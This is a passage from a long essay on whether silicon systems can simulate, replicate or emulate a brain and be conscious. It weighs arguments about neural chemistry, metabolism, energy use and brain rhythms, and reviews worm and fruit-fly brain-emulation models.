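- A system implements a computation when its states follow the computation's rules under some matching, including in situations that don't arise.
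- It intrinsically realises the computation when the states in that matching are also its own, meaning that the differences between them affect how it responds to disturbances.
- It duplicates another system when it has the same relevant physical constitution as well as the same organisation.

They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. External simulation isn't enough, and duplication isn't necessary. This is close to Fetzer's judgement that simulation is too weak a standard and emulation too strong, but "intrinsic realisation" is more precise than "the same or similar processes".

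The lamps show how one could test for it. Suppose three boxes give the same flashes in response to any sequence of button presses over ten seconds. The first contains the two lamps. The second contains a list of what the front lamp should do for each of the 1,024 possible sequences. The third contains a long chain of circuits with a separate pair of parts for each second, and the box uses each pair only once.

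Suppose someone holds the hidden lamp off. In the box with two lamps, the front lamp goes out a second later and stays out, whatever anyone does with the button. To get the same result from the chain of circuits, someone would have to hold off a different part for every second. The box with the list has no hidden lamp to hold. Nobody could tell the boxes apart by pressing the button, but interfering with their insides shows that they are organised differently.

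Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on intrinsically realised organisation, then any system that realises the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof is useful because it clarifies what a critic has to identify, which is something that a brain has and the machine lacks. Calling the machine a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness.

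Lerchner would reject the "if", because he thinks any conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical constitution. But he says his argument doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. Even if he is right, silicon might have a suitable constitution.

### A brain model on an ordinary processor

In the replacement argument, each chip does the job of a particular neuron. An ordinary computer running a model of a brain instead stores numbers for each neuron in memory, and a processor reads them, calculates new ones and writes them back.

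A program for the two lamps needs more than the two memory cells that hold the lamps' states. Suppose the front lamp is off, the hidden lamp is on, and nobody is pressing the button. The program copies the hidden lamp's state into the front lamp's cell, which now holds "on". If it then copies the front lamp's cell into the hidden lamp's, both lamps end up on, but according to the table the hidden lamp should be off. To avoid this, the program can save the front lamp's old state in a third cell before changing anything, but nothing in the original box corresponds to that cell.

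Whether the computer has the lamps' causal organisation depends on the level of description. If we look at the two main cells once a second, all eight results in the table follow reliably. Changing the hidden lamp's cell changes the front lamp's cell a second later, as it should, so the computer does more than represent the lamps to somebody who knows the code. In the hardware, though, neither cell acts directly on the other. Every influence passes through the processor and sometimes through the spare cell, so the physical parts are organised quite differently from the lamps.

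Chalmers thinks the less direct route doesn't matter. He imagines demons taking over the jobs of individual neurons. One demon then replaces two neighbouring demons, and the merging continues until a single demon does everything by updating marks on slips of paper. The result is like Searle's Chinese Room with a model of a brain as its rulebook. Chalmers argues that the experiences would continue throughout and would belong to the whole system, so the demon need not share them, just as Searle need not understand Chinese.

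But replacing a neuron with a chip preserves the pattern of connections, whereas merging two demons changes it. When one demon takes over from two, a signal that used to pass between them becomes a note that the remaining demon writes and later reads. The organisation survives among the marks on the paper, but not among the things that move the marks. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on how the moving parts are connected can therefore accept the replacement argument for chips and reject it for the demon.

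Supporters of integrated information theory take this position. The theory holds that consciousness depends on the power of a system's physical parts to affect one another. According to Kanai and Ma, Graham Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that an ordinary computer could therefore match another system's functions perfectly without matching its consciousness. Kanai and Ma reply that choosing the hardware components as the relevant parts is itself an outsider's decision, and that one system might be conscious at several levels. They leave open whether an ordinary computer could be conscious, and nobody can reasonably claim more until somebody shows which level matters for consciousness.

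The case for mentality is better. If Anna's belief that the cyclist is hurt consists in its causes and effects, then it depends on the connection between seeing him hold his knee and stopping. A brain model controlling a body could preserve that connection whatever route the signals took through its memory, but it would have to run fast enough. A processor that updated a billion neurons a second would take 86 seconds to update every neuron in a human brain once, so the model of Anna would drive past the cyclist well before it recognised his bicycle. Many processors working together could reduce the delay.

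Rounding is less of a problem. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, while quantities in the brain may vary continuously. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy, so they can hardly depend on the tenth decimal place to work properly. A rounded model might not do what Anna does on a given day, but it could do what she might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

The doubts about ordinary processors also don't apply to silicon in general. Engineers could try to build a chip with a separate physical part for every neuron, connected as the neurons are, so that the hardware itself had the brain's organisation. This assumes that silicon parts can do everything relevant that neurons do. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells)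 and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Under such laws, no silicon system would ever be conscious, even if Chalmers is right that the same organisation always brings the same experience.

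## Do the brain's processes depend on its materials?

Fetzer allowed that replicating something may sometimes require emulating it. If thinking is like that, his second and third standards come to the same thing:

1. A machine replicates a human thinker only if it runs the same or similar processes.
2. Those processes can run only in living neural tissue.
3. Therefore, any machine that replicates a human thinker is made of living neural tissue.
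4. Therefore, any machine that replicates a human thinker also emulates one, and no silicon chip does either.

Silicon fails emulation by definition. On this argument, it would also fail replication because neurons can do something chips can't, which is a much better reason than a definition. Premise 2 is a claim about physics and chemistry, so evidence can count for or against it.

The premise is stronger than necessary to exclude silicon. Suppose that neural tissue and some synthetic gel could both run the processes, but silicon could not. Silicon would then fail to replicate a thinker, but the gel would replicate one without emulating it, so the two standards would remain distinct. Premise 2 would also show only that silicon can't think the way people do, and a machine might still think by some other process.

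### What neurons do besides firing

In the simplest picture of the brain, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and, if the total is high enough, fires an electrical pulse. The pulse makes the neuron release chemicals at its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. If neurons did nothing else important, many kinds of switch could take their place.

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's materials do many different jobs. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is the mind a program?*, she lists what ATP does besides supplying cells with energy. ATP spreads waves of activity through astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and these waves alter what nearby neurons do. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be the main cause of the growing need for sleep.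 Neurons also use ATP to make another messenger, cyclic AMP, which can change a neuron's response to later signals in less than a second.

A chip runs on electricity and doesn't need ATP as fuel. But an engineer who left ATP out would also lose the signals it carries, and would have to provide them in some other way. Cao argues more generally that a thing's function limits what it can be made of. Almost anything heavy can hold a door open, but far fewer things can serve as a fuel, a message between cells and an ingredient of a second message, as ATP does. Many other parts of the brain also have several functions.

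However, one substitute needn't do all the jobs. A chip could get its energy from a power supply and keep a count in place of adenosine. The count would rise while the chip was active and fall while it rested, and a higher count would make firing harder. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, but this counter doesn't simulate proteins. Her argument is strongest for processes whose effects couldn't be reproduced by something so simple.

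Readers of the forum post raised a similar doubt. One suggested that fluctuations in ATP might only be a source of error, which the brain has enough redundancy to absorb. The post's author replied that with so many mechanisms that might matter, at least one probably does. That is plausible, but the case against silicon also requires that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computing resources to imitate, as another exchange under the post brought out.

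Cao doubts that a very different material could have the functional organisation of a whole brain, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing specific skills under restricted conditions. She says that she is not discussing consciousness. Her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience, because she doubts only that silicon could have that organisation.

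### A gas that spreads between neurons

Nitric oxide is a good test of how much the chemistry matters. Neurons store most of their chemical messengers in tiny packets and release them at synapses, where they mainly affect one neighbouring cell. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so neurons can't store it in packets. An enzyme makes it when calcium enters an active neuron. It spreads in every direction, reaches cells that have no synapse with the neuron that made it, and soon disappears. In those cells it can trigger the production of another messenger, which can make synapses stronger or weaker.

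Godfrey-Smith points out in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that blood vessels and glial cells release and absorb such molecules too. Nitric oxide also relaxes blood vessel walls, which increases blood flow.

The gas affects cells based on where they are, not how they are connected. In a simple example, five neurons sit in a row with no synapses between them. Neuron C becomes active and makes 16 units of gas. At each step, half the gas at every position stays there and a quarter moves to each side.

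| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a recently active synapse grows stronger if at least 4 units of gas reach it. Recently active synapses on B, C and D then grow stronger, and those on A and E don't. Nobody could predict this from a wiring diagram and a record of which neurons fired. If B and E swapped places, the wiring diagram would be the same, but E's synapses would grow stronger instead of B's.

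A chip that copied only the firing and the connections would therefore get the learning wrong. To do the job, it would also need:

- a record of each neuron's position
- a number for the amount of gas at each position
- a rule for how the gas spreads and disappears
- a rule for how it changes synapses.

In this example, that takes a few additions and multiplications. A real brain has three dimensions, billions of neurons and many other messengers, so the calculation would be vastly bigger but of the same kind.

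The chip would contain no nitric oxide, so whether it can run the same process depends on how the process is described. If the process is "active synapses near an active neuron grow stronger", the gas is only the brain's way of carrying it out, and the chip can use stored numbers instead. The chip can't run the process if it is "nitric oxide molecules bind to an enzyme", because the gas is then part of it. The first description explains how the five neurons learn. The chemistry matters for thinking only if it has further effects that this description leaves out.

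Blood flow may be one of these. It feeds the brain's cells, but Cao and the neuroscientist Christopher Moore have proposed that it also plays a part in how neurons process information. If it does, a brain made entirely of chips would have to include the influence of widening blood vessels, even though it would have no cells to feed and wouldn't need blood.

A single chip surrounded by living neurons has to release real molecules, because its neighbours can't respond to a number in its memory. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a hypothetical circuit that stores real neurotransmitter at each end and releases it on command. A chip in a living brain would need a similar mechanism for every chemical its neighbours respond to, and sensors for every chemical they release. Chalmers's replacement argument involves a long series of brains that are part chip and part neuron. The chemistry makes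 each of them much harder to build, but most of it becomes unnecessary once the last neuron has been replaced.

### Metabolism and small differences

Godfrey-Smith also gives a more general reason to think that chips would differ from neurons. Metabolism, the chemistry by which living things obtain energy and maintain themselves, takes place at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He argues that the brain's handling of information is intertwined with this activity, as nitric oxide illustrates.

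He thinks a robot can really perceive and learn, if we describe perceiving and learning broadly enough. But it does so differently in detail, and he thinks that having experiences like ours may depend on the detail. For example, a neuron changes just by being used, so it doesn't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. Engineers design computers not to change through use, except where a program specifies it.

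This is also Godfrey-Smith's objection to replacing neurons with chips that "do the same thing". He says in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023) that sameness of function comes in degrees. One chip might respond a millisecond late, and another might let through slightly fewer ions. These differences would add up as more neurons were replaced, so Anna's behaviour and experience might both change gradually. Chalmers's argument requires her behaviour to stay the same while her experience changes.

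Chalmers answers here, as he does about rounding, that neurons are noisy anyway. If a neuron's response time varies at random between 4 and 6 milliseconds, a chip that takes 5 responds as the neuron could have. Godfrey-Smith replies that small differences compound over time because neurons change with use.

Small differences probably do compound, but they would compound without any chips. The two runs of the calculation that started from 0.3 and 0.3001 followed the same rule and soon gave unrelated values. If Anna had slept ten minutes longer last Tuesday, her brain would be in a different state today, but she would still have a human mind. Godfrey-Smith's objection requires a difference in the rule itself, such as a chip that didn't change with use. An engineer who knew how neurons change could build chips that changed in a similar way. Nobody fully knows this yet, so his objection does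 show that Chalmers's chips are harder to specify than they sound.

The philosopher of science Alex Rosenberg argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (2018) that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain how experience arises from living activity, largely because of how metabolism divides into modules. If metabolism does divide into fairly separate parts, engineers have a better chance of copying the parts that handle information and leaving out the rest.

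### Energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, makes a simpler argument:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material.
3. Therefore, information processing depends on the material.

Thagard says that one thing depends on another when changing the second causes important changes in the first. He admits that such dependence may not carry over from one step to the next. For example, the cost of delivering a letter depends on the van's fuel, but the words in the letter don't. He concludes only that the material matters in some important real cases.

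The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or around 20 watts. According to a 2020 estimate that he cites, an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time. That is as much as a nuclear power plant produces, and 25 million times what the brain uses.

But Thagard also gives figures for an IBM chip designed to work more like a brain, which has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 of these chips, which together would use about 6,000 watts. That figure leaves out the power needed to connect the chips, and their neurons do much less than living ones. Even so, 6,000 watts is only 300 times what the brain uses, and the half-gigawatt estimate is for silicon too. Most of the gap between that estimate and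 the brain's power use therefore seems to come from the computers' design, not their material.

Energy also affects speed, and Thagard's argument is stronger here. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten, and he remarks that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful. But this doesn't rule out silicon, whose circuits switch far faster than neurons fire.

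Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, uses energy to explain why brains might be so hard to copy. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything we know the system can do and that could feasibly be run in a fundamentally different material. She thinks the brain fails this test because it evolved under pressure to use what its materials offered.

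Chirimuuta gives the example of a person signalling with one arm. A digital code uses two positions, up and down, which gives one bit of information. If the person uses the angle of the arm instead, and an observer can tell eight angles apart, one arm gives three bits. But this code depends on how arms move, so it is hard to transfer to something that moves differently. Chirimuuta argues that brains similarly use as many properties of living cells as they can. A digital computer relies on few of its material's properties and uses energy, for example to run cooling fans, to stop the others from interfering.

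This is a good explanation of why brains use so little energy, but it doesn't rule out other materials doing the same things. Three signal arms with two positions each can send the same three bits as one arm with eight. Chirimuuta replies that for a whole brain, with all its chemistry, the extra resources required would be too great. She concludes that AI with the full range of human capacities, including understanding and consciousness, isn't feasible on digital hardware, though she allows that computers may have some alien form of intelligence.

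The answer works only if a model has to include most of the chemistry. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this, and cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of a circuit in the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She also discusses the philosopher Zoe Drayson's objection that although the brain's material affects how it computes, the computation is a formal pattern that doesn't inherently depend on any particular material. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that brains follow a formal system, and that even if they do, a copy might need "a data centre the size of Asia".

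If she is right about the cost, nobody will replicate a brain in silicon. But that would not show that the brain's processes can run only in neural tissue, as premise 2 requires, because Fetzer's definition of replication sets no limit on cost.

### Brain rhythms and experience

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) suggests that the make-up of nervous systems makes a big difference to felt experience and a smaller one to intelligence. He focuses mainly on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These rhythms arise as charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them.

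The rhythms and the firing of neurons affect each other. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and other neurons are sending it 9. If the local rhythm adds 2 units at its peak and takes away 2 at its trough, the neuron fires at the peak but not at the trough, although the other neurons send it the same input both times.

Many neuroscientists think the brain's rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges the controversy, but points out that the rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in animals as different as people, flies and octopuses. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates, so that they could tell from the flies' brain activity which object the flies were attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers used a reward circuit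 in the brain to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more, and one of their brain rhythms synchronised with its flicker.

The experiment links rhythms with attention, but the researchers changed the reward, not the rhythm. Experiments on people come closer to showing a cause. When a device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised, people did better on memory tasks, but this is evidence about memory, which is part of cognition, and not directly about feeling. Block has also asked Godfrey-Smith why, if rhythms matter so much to our experience, electric lights that flicker at various rates don't obviously alter it. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question and left it open.

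A computer can calculate what the rhythms would do. For the neuron with a threshold of 10, the program would only have to add or subtract 2 at the right moments to make the neuron fire when it should. Godfrey-Smith replies that calculating a rhythm is not the same as having one. This difference counts against the computer only if the physical rhythm contributes something to experience besides its effects on firing. The experiments can't show whether it does, because every brain studied had both the rhythm and its effects.

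He says a conscious machine might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as us, but it would need new hardware with something like cell membranes, so that the sizes and shapes of its parts affected the rhythms. Like the synthetic gel, such a machine might replicate what matters in a brain without emulating it, while today's computers do neither.

### Is being alive necessary for consciousness?

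In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts incoming signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of these signals come from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat and breathing. The brain predicts them to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive, and Seth thinks emotion and the basic feeling of being a self come from this regulation.

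A robot can also predict how long its battery will last and return to its charger in time. Seth's best answer is that a living thing has to regulate itself in a much deeper way. A robot with a flat battery can be recharged and restarted a year later, but a cell that stops maintaining itself soon falls apart. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why self-maintenance should feel like anything. Bacteria maintain themselves too, and most people doubt that they feel anything, so being alive can hardly be enough for feeling. It might still be necessary, but to establish that, Seth would have to identify something that being alive contributes to feeling and that a well-designed robot would lack.

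In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Block responded that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and that "we would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant". In a 2025 paper on whether only "meat machines" can be conscious, he distinguished the computational role of a brain process from the biological mechanism that plays the role, and argued that consciousness may require the mechanism. If so, a simple animal might be a better candidate for consciousness than a very clever computer.

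Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, explains how this differs from Cao's view. Cao thinks biology matters because only biological material can perform certain functions. Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond the functions it performs. So Block's view doesn't support premise 2. If he is right, a silicon machine might run every process in Anna's brain, at the level of its computations, and still feel nothing because it lacked the right mechanism. It would replicate her thinking without emulating her, and Fetzer's two standards would remain distinct. (Pelczar rejects both views. He argues that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain would have the same mental life, whatever went on in between.)

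The fact that Block points to is a reason for caution, but the systems we are sure about have many other things in common. For instance, they all evolved and contain a lot of water. Godfrey-Smith objects that Block needs a reason to connect electrochemical signalling in particular with feeling. He suggests instead that brains have such signalling because chemical synapses, though slower than purely electrical connections, are easier to modify and so help an animal learn.

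Godfrey-Smith thinks brain rhythms do better. A person's experience at any moment combines what she is looking at with background sounds, her mood and how her body feels, and brain rhythms similarly respond to many influences at once. But the surface of a pond also responds to wind, rain and swimming ducks at once, and nobody takes that as a sign that it has experiences. The resemblance between brain rhythms and experience may be a useful clue about where to look in a brain, but it doesn't explain why there should be any feeling there.

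### Other species and artificial parts

If different materials can already support the same mental states, premise 2 is doubtful. Philosophers used to regard such multiple realizability as close to obvious, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that several have recently questioned how common it is.

In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) think it is very common for different physical systems to support the same mental processes. They point out that brains with very different structures support similar kinds of learning and decision-making. Slime moulds and amoebae, which have no neurons, also change their behaviour in response to experience. Researchers have connected cultures of living neurons to robots and found that the cells' behaviour is more goal-directed when they receive feedback from the world.

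These cases count against the idea that learning needs a brain. They are weaker evidence about silicon, because slime moulds, amoebae and cultured neurons are all living cells with a metabolism. Rouleau and Levin also mention machines, whose results they say are often indistinguishable from those of organisms. In Fetzer's terms, however, indistinguishable results are evidence of simulation, not replication. Rouleau and Levin acknowledge that nobody can measure sentience directly, so similar behaviour in two species can't prove that they have similar feelings.

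Comparing species can also support the view that the brain's processes depend on its materials. Flies have no cortex, yet they sleep, attend to objects, and have electrical rhythms somewhat like ours. Godfrey-Smith takes this to mean that the layout of a nervous system can vary a great deal while the basic activity of its cells stays much the same. If he is right, that shared activity may be what matters, and computers don't have it.

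Artificial parts test this more directly, because they replace living material with something else. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into chemical signals, which make the hearing nerve fire. A cochlear implant replaces them with around twenty electrodes. Many users can follow a conversation, although music often sounds poor. So at this step in hearing, the chemistry is only a means of making the nerve fire, and even a crude electrical substitute works fairly well.

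The implant is at the edge of the nervous system, though, and the living brain behind it learns to interpret the unfamiliar signals. Nobody has replaced a part of the brain that does the understanding. Thagard warns that even the heart, a simpler organ, has been hard to replace. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, but decades later such hearts were still only temporary replacements, partly because of problems with durability and power. A region of the brain does far more than a heart, which is mainly a pump. Still, these are engineering problems, and they don't show that only muscle can pump blood.

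### How much detail should count?

Defenders of silicon can always describe a process more coarsely. Neurons release chemicals and chips don't, but both receive signals and respond to them. If that were enough for replication, a thermostat would qualify too. Chirimuuta reasonably requires a description that accounts for everything the brain is known to do. For the five neurons in a row, a description that mentions only firing and wiring is too coarse, because it doesn't predict which synapses will grow stronger. Adding the amount of gas at each position makes that prediction possible, and adding the structure of the gas molecule doesn't change the prediction.

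The same test could also show that chemistry matters. If researchers had to keep adding chemical detail to predict what a brain would do, until they were tracking individual molecules, no simpler description would be good enough. *Is the mind a program?* argues that this is likely, because each detail depends on others, such as temperature and the movement of ions. But every physical system depends on such details to some extent. One commenter mentioned a laptop with a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, but nobody would describe its software in terms of wiring. How much detail is needed depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. Predicting exactly when each of Anna's neurons will fire may well require tracking molecules, while predicting that she will remember the cyclist tomorrow may not.

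Philosophers have often made the opposite objection, that if mental states depended on too much detail, even two people couldn't share one. Suppose Anna and her sister each stub a toe. Their brains differ in billions of small ways, so if having the same pain required the same detailed activity, they would not have the same pain. Anna wouldn't even have the same pain twice, since her neurons never respond in quite the same way.

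Cao cites a reply from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who say that we should describe mental states and brains at the same level of detail. Anna, her sister and perhaps an octopus all have "pain" in a broad sense, but their brains are also broadly alike. Their brains differ in many ways when we describe them in fine detail, but their pains may also differ at that level. Godfrey-Smith similarly distinguishes being in pain from being in a particular kind of pain.

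This answers the complaint, because the sisters can have similar pains without identical ones. But it also makes premise 2 harder to defend, because Fetzer's definition of replication requires only the same or similar processes. If two brains can differ in billions of details and still be similar enough, a silicon system might be too, unless the details it lacks matter more than those on which the sisters differ. Researchers could test this one detail at a time. For example, they could leave nitric oxide out of a model of an animal's brain and check whether the model still learned as the animal does. If it didn't, they could add the gas back as a set of numbers and see whether that was enough. They could learn a good deal from such experiments about which parts of the chemistry matter for learning and memory, but much less about feeling, because a model that learned exactly as the animal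 did might still feel nothing.

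## Can silicon emulate a brain in the other senses of the word?

Silicon fails Fetzer's standard of emulation because his definition includes a condition on what a system is made of. Other people who use the word usually don't intend such a condition. Computer scientists use it for one machine running programs written for another, and many neuroscientists use it for a computer model that works the way a brain does. Whether silicon can emulate a brain in the neuroscientists' sense depends on what researchers can find out and build.

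### A games console on a phone

Game Boy games consist of instructions for the console's processor, and a phone's processor can't run them directly. An emulator is a program that reads each instruction and makes the phone do what the console would have done. For example, the number 128 makes a Game Boy add the contents of two storage slots, A and B, and put the result in A. Each slot can hold a number from 0 to 255. If A holds 200 and B holds 100, the sum is 300, which doesn't fit, so the console stores 300 − 256 = 44 and switches on a marker to show that the sum overflowed. A phone could store 300, so the emulator has to subtract the 256 and keep track of the marker itself.

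Someone could instead write a new program that looks and plays like the original game. But suppose the original has a fault that resets a player's score to zero after 255. The new program would have the fault only if its programmer had noticed and copied it. The emulator reproduces the fault automatically, because it follows the instructions that cause it.

Emulation in the computer-science sense doesn't require the two machines to be made of the same material. A Game Boy and a phone that emulates it both contain silicon chips, but a machine made of brass gears would also emulate the Game Boy if it could carry out the same instructions, though it would be far too slow to play on.

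This sense is hard to apply directly to brains. Nintendo's engineers knew every instruction the Game Boy's processor could carry out, but nobody knows what the brain's basic instructions are, or whether it has any, so anyone who wants to emulate a brain must first decide what to copy.

### Brain emulation

In a 2008 roadmap for what they called whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulating a brain from emulating one. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts their framework. Under it, a model simulates a brain if it gives the same outputs from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. It emulates the brain if it also reproduces the brain's "internal causal dynamics", meaning how the parts affect one another, at the level of detail the modellers choose.

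A language model trained on Anna's diary illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating her brain. The model might imitate Anna's style and opinions very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that it had none. The diary model can't do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain.

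The example is a good argument for wanting more than a diary, but it doesn't separate the two standards cleanly. An invented holiday is a wrong output, so the diary model doesn't even simulate Anna once the questions cover her childhood. A clearer case would be a model that described the holiday correctly because Anna's sister had told its developers about it, since it would give Anna's answer without having anything like her memory. An emulation of her brain also wouldn't be more reliable than she is. If she sincerely remembers a holiday that never happened, the emulation should remember it too.

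Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for emulation, which they call "minimal brain emulation". They choose its requirements from seven scales of detail.

| Feature | Least detailed | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | A complete and verified map |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
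| Plasticity (change through experience) | None | Connections grow and disappear |
| Each neuron | A simple unit that doesn't fire pulses | Several connected compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster |

A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Its faithfulness depends on how well its predictions match a real brain. The scales concern what a model represents, not what the computer is made of.

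Some researchers use "emulation" for something much weaker. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training models purely to predict an animal's behaviour and brain activity, without trying to represent the mechanism. The data needed would be large but obtainable. Recording from 128 places in each of 15 rodent brains, a thousand times a second for two years, would give about 120 trillion measurements, similar to Mitelut's estimate of the training data for GPT-4.

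Mitelut conjectures that such an emulator could even be conscious, because conscious states depend on patterns of activity and not on what causes them. One piece of evidence is that surgeons can make an awake patient feel an emotion or see an image by stimulating the brain with an electrode. However, the electrode only starts the activity, and a living brain produces the rest, so this is weak evidence about a model that has no brain to stimulate.

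The next table compares these uses of the word with Fetzer's three standards.

| Standard | Outputs | Process | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetzer's simulation | Same | Any | Any |
| Fetzer's replication | Same | Same or similar | Any |
| Fetzer's emulation | Same | Same or similar | Same kind |
| Emulation of a games console | Same | Carries out the same instructions | Any |
| Mitelut's neural emulator | Same, including brain activity | Any | Any |
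| Brain emulation | Same | Same causal dynamics at a chosen level | Any |

Only Fetzer's emulation excludes silicon by definition. Brain emulation is closest to what he calls replication, since both require a shared process and allow any material. They differ mainly because brain emulation requires choosing a biological level of description, such as neurons or molecules, while Fetzer's definition leaves the level open. A machine that reasoned through the same steps as a person, but had nothing corresponding to neurons, might replicate the person's reasoning in Fetzer's sense without being a brain emulation.

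### How far the work has got

To build a brain emulation, researchers need a map of the connections between neurons, called a connectome, and recordings of the neurons' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues give these approximate figures for four species.

| Species | Neurons | Neurons in the largest detailed map | Neurons in a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 300 | 136 |
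| Fruit fly | 166,000 in the brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 127,400 |
| Mouse | 70 million in the brain | 120,000 | 231,000 |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | 16,000 | 86 billion |

The human model is the furthest from being an emulation, although it looks the most impressive. Its builders could add as many neurons as their computers had room for, but they had no map showing how to connect them.

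**The worm.** Researchers published the worm's first connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. They now have about ten more connectomes of the worm. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, represents 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. The model lacks more than half of the real worm's neurons and most of its behaviour.

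It also lacks neuropeptides, a large family of chemical messengers that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model of the worm includes. This is a serious gap. In one experiment, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because some neurons also communicate outside their synapses. A model that contains only firing and connections would miss this communication, just as it would miss nitric oxide.

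**The fruit fly.** In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of almost the whole fly brain, based on its connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron loses half its charge at each step and fires at 10. If it receives 6 units at every step, its charge goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, and it fires. If it receives 4, its charge goes from 4 to 6 to 7 to 7.5 and never reaches 8, so it never fires.

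Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which they set using a feeding neuron's known response to sugar. They then activated or silenced particular neurons in the model to predict the effects on feeding and grooming circuits, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. Of the 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. This is much better evidence of a shared process than lifelike behaviour, because it concerns what particular neurons do and what happens without them. Still, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of neuromodulation.

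In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, attracted wide attention by giving this model a virtual body. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The virtual fly's body is controlled by only a few of these, which the company compares to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The company also added a model of the fly's visual system, but describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

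The brain model sends a signal such as "go forward", and a separate program that has already learned to imitate walking flies works out how to move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and Eon's model contains none of them. The virtual fly also can't learn or get hungry. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu telling the magazine The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

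The "digital sphinx" in that headline shows how little a realistic walk can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to the virtual body of a fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues say that it isn't a brain emulation, because its parts have lost their biological meaning. They expect that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, since all the learning took place in the artificial network.

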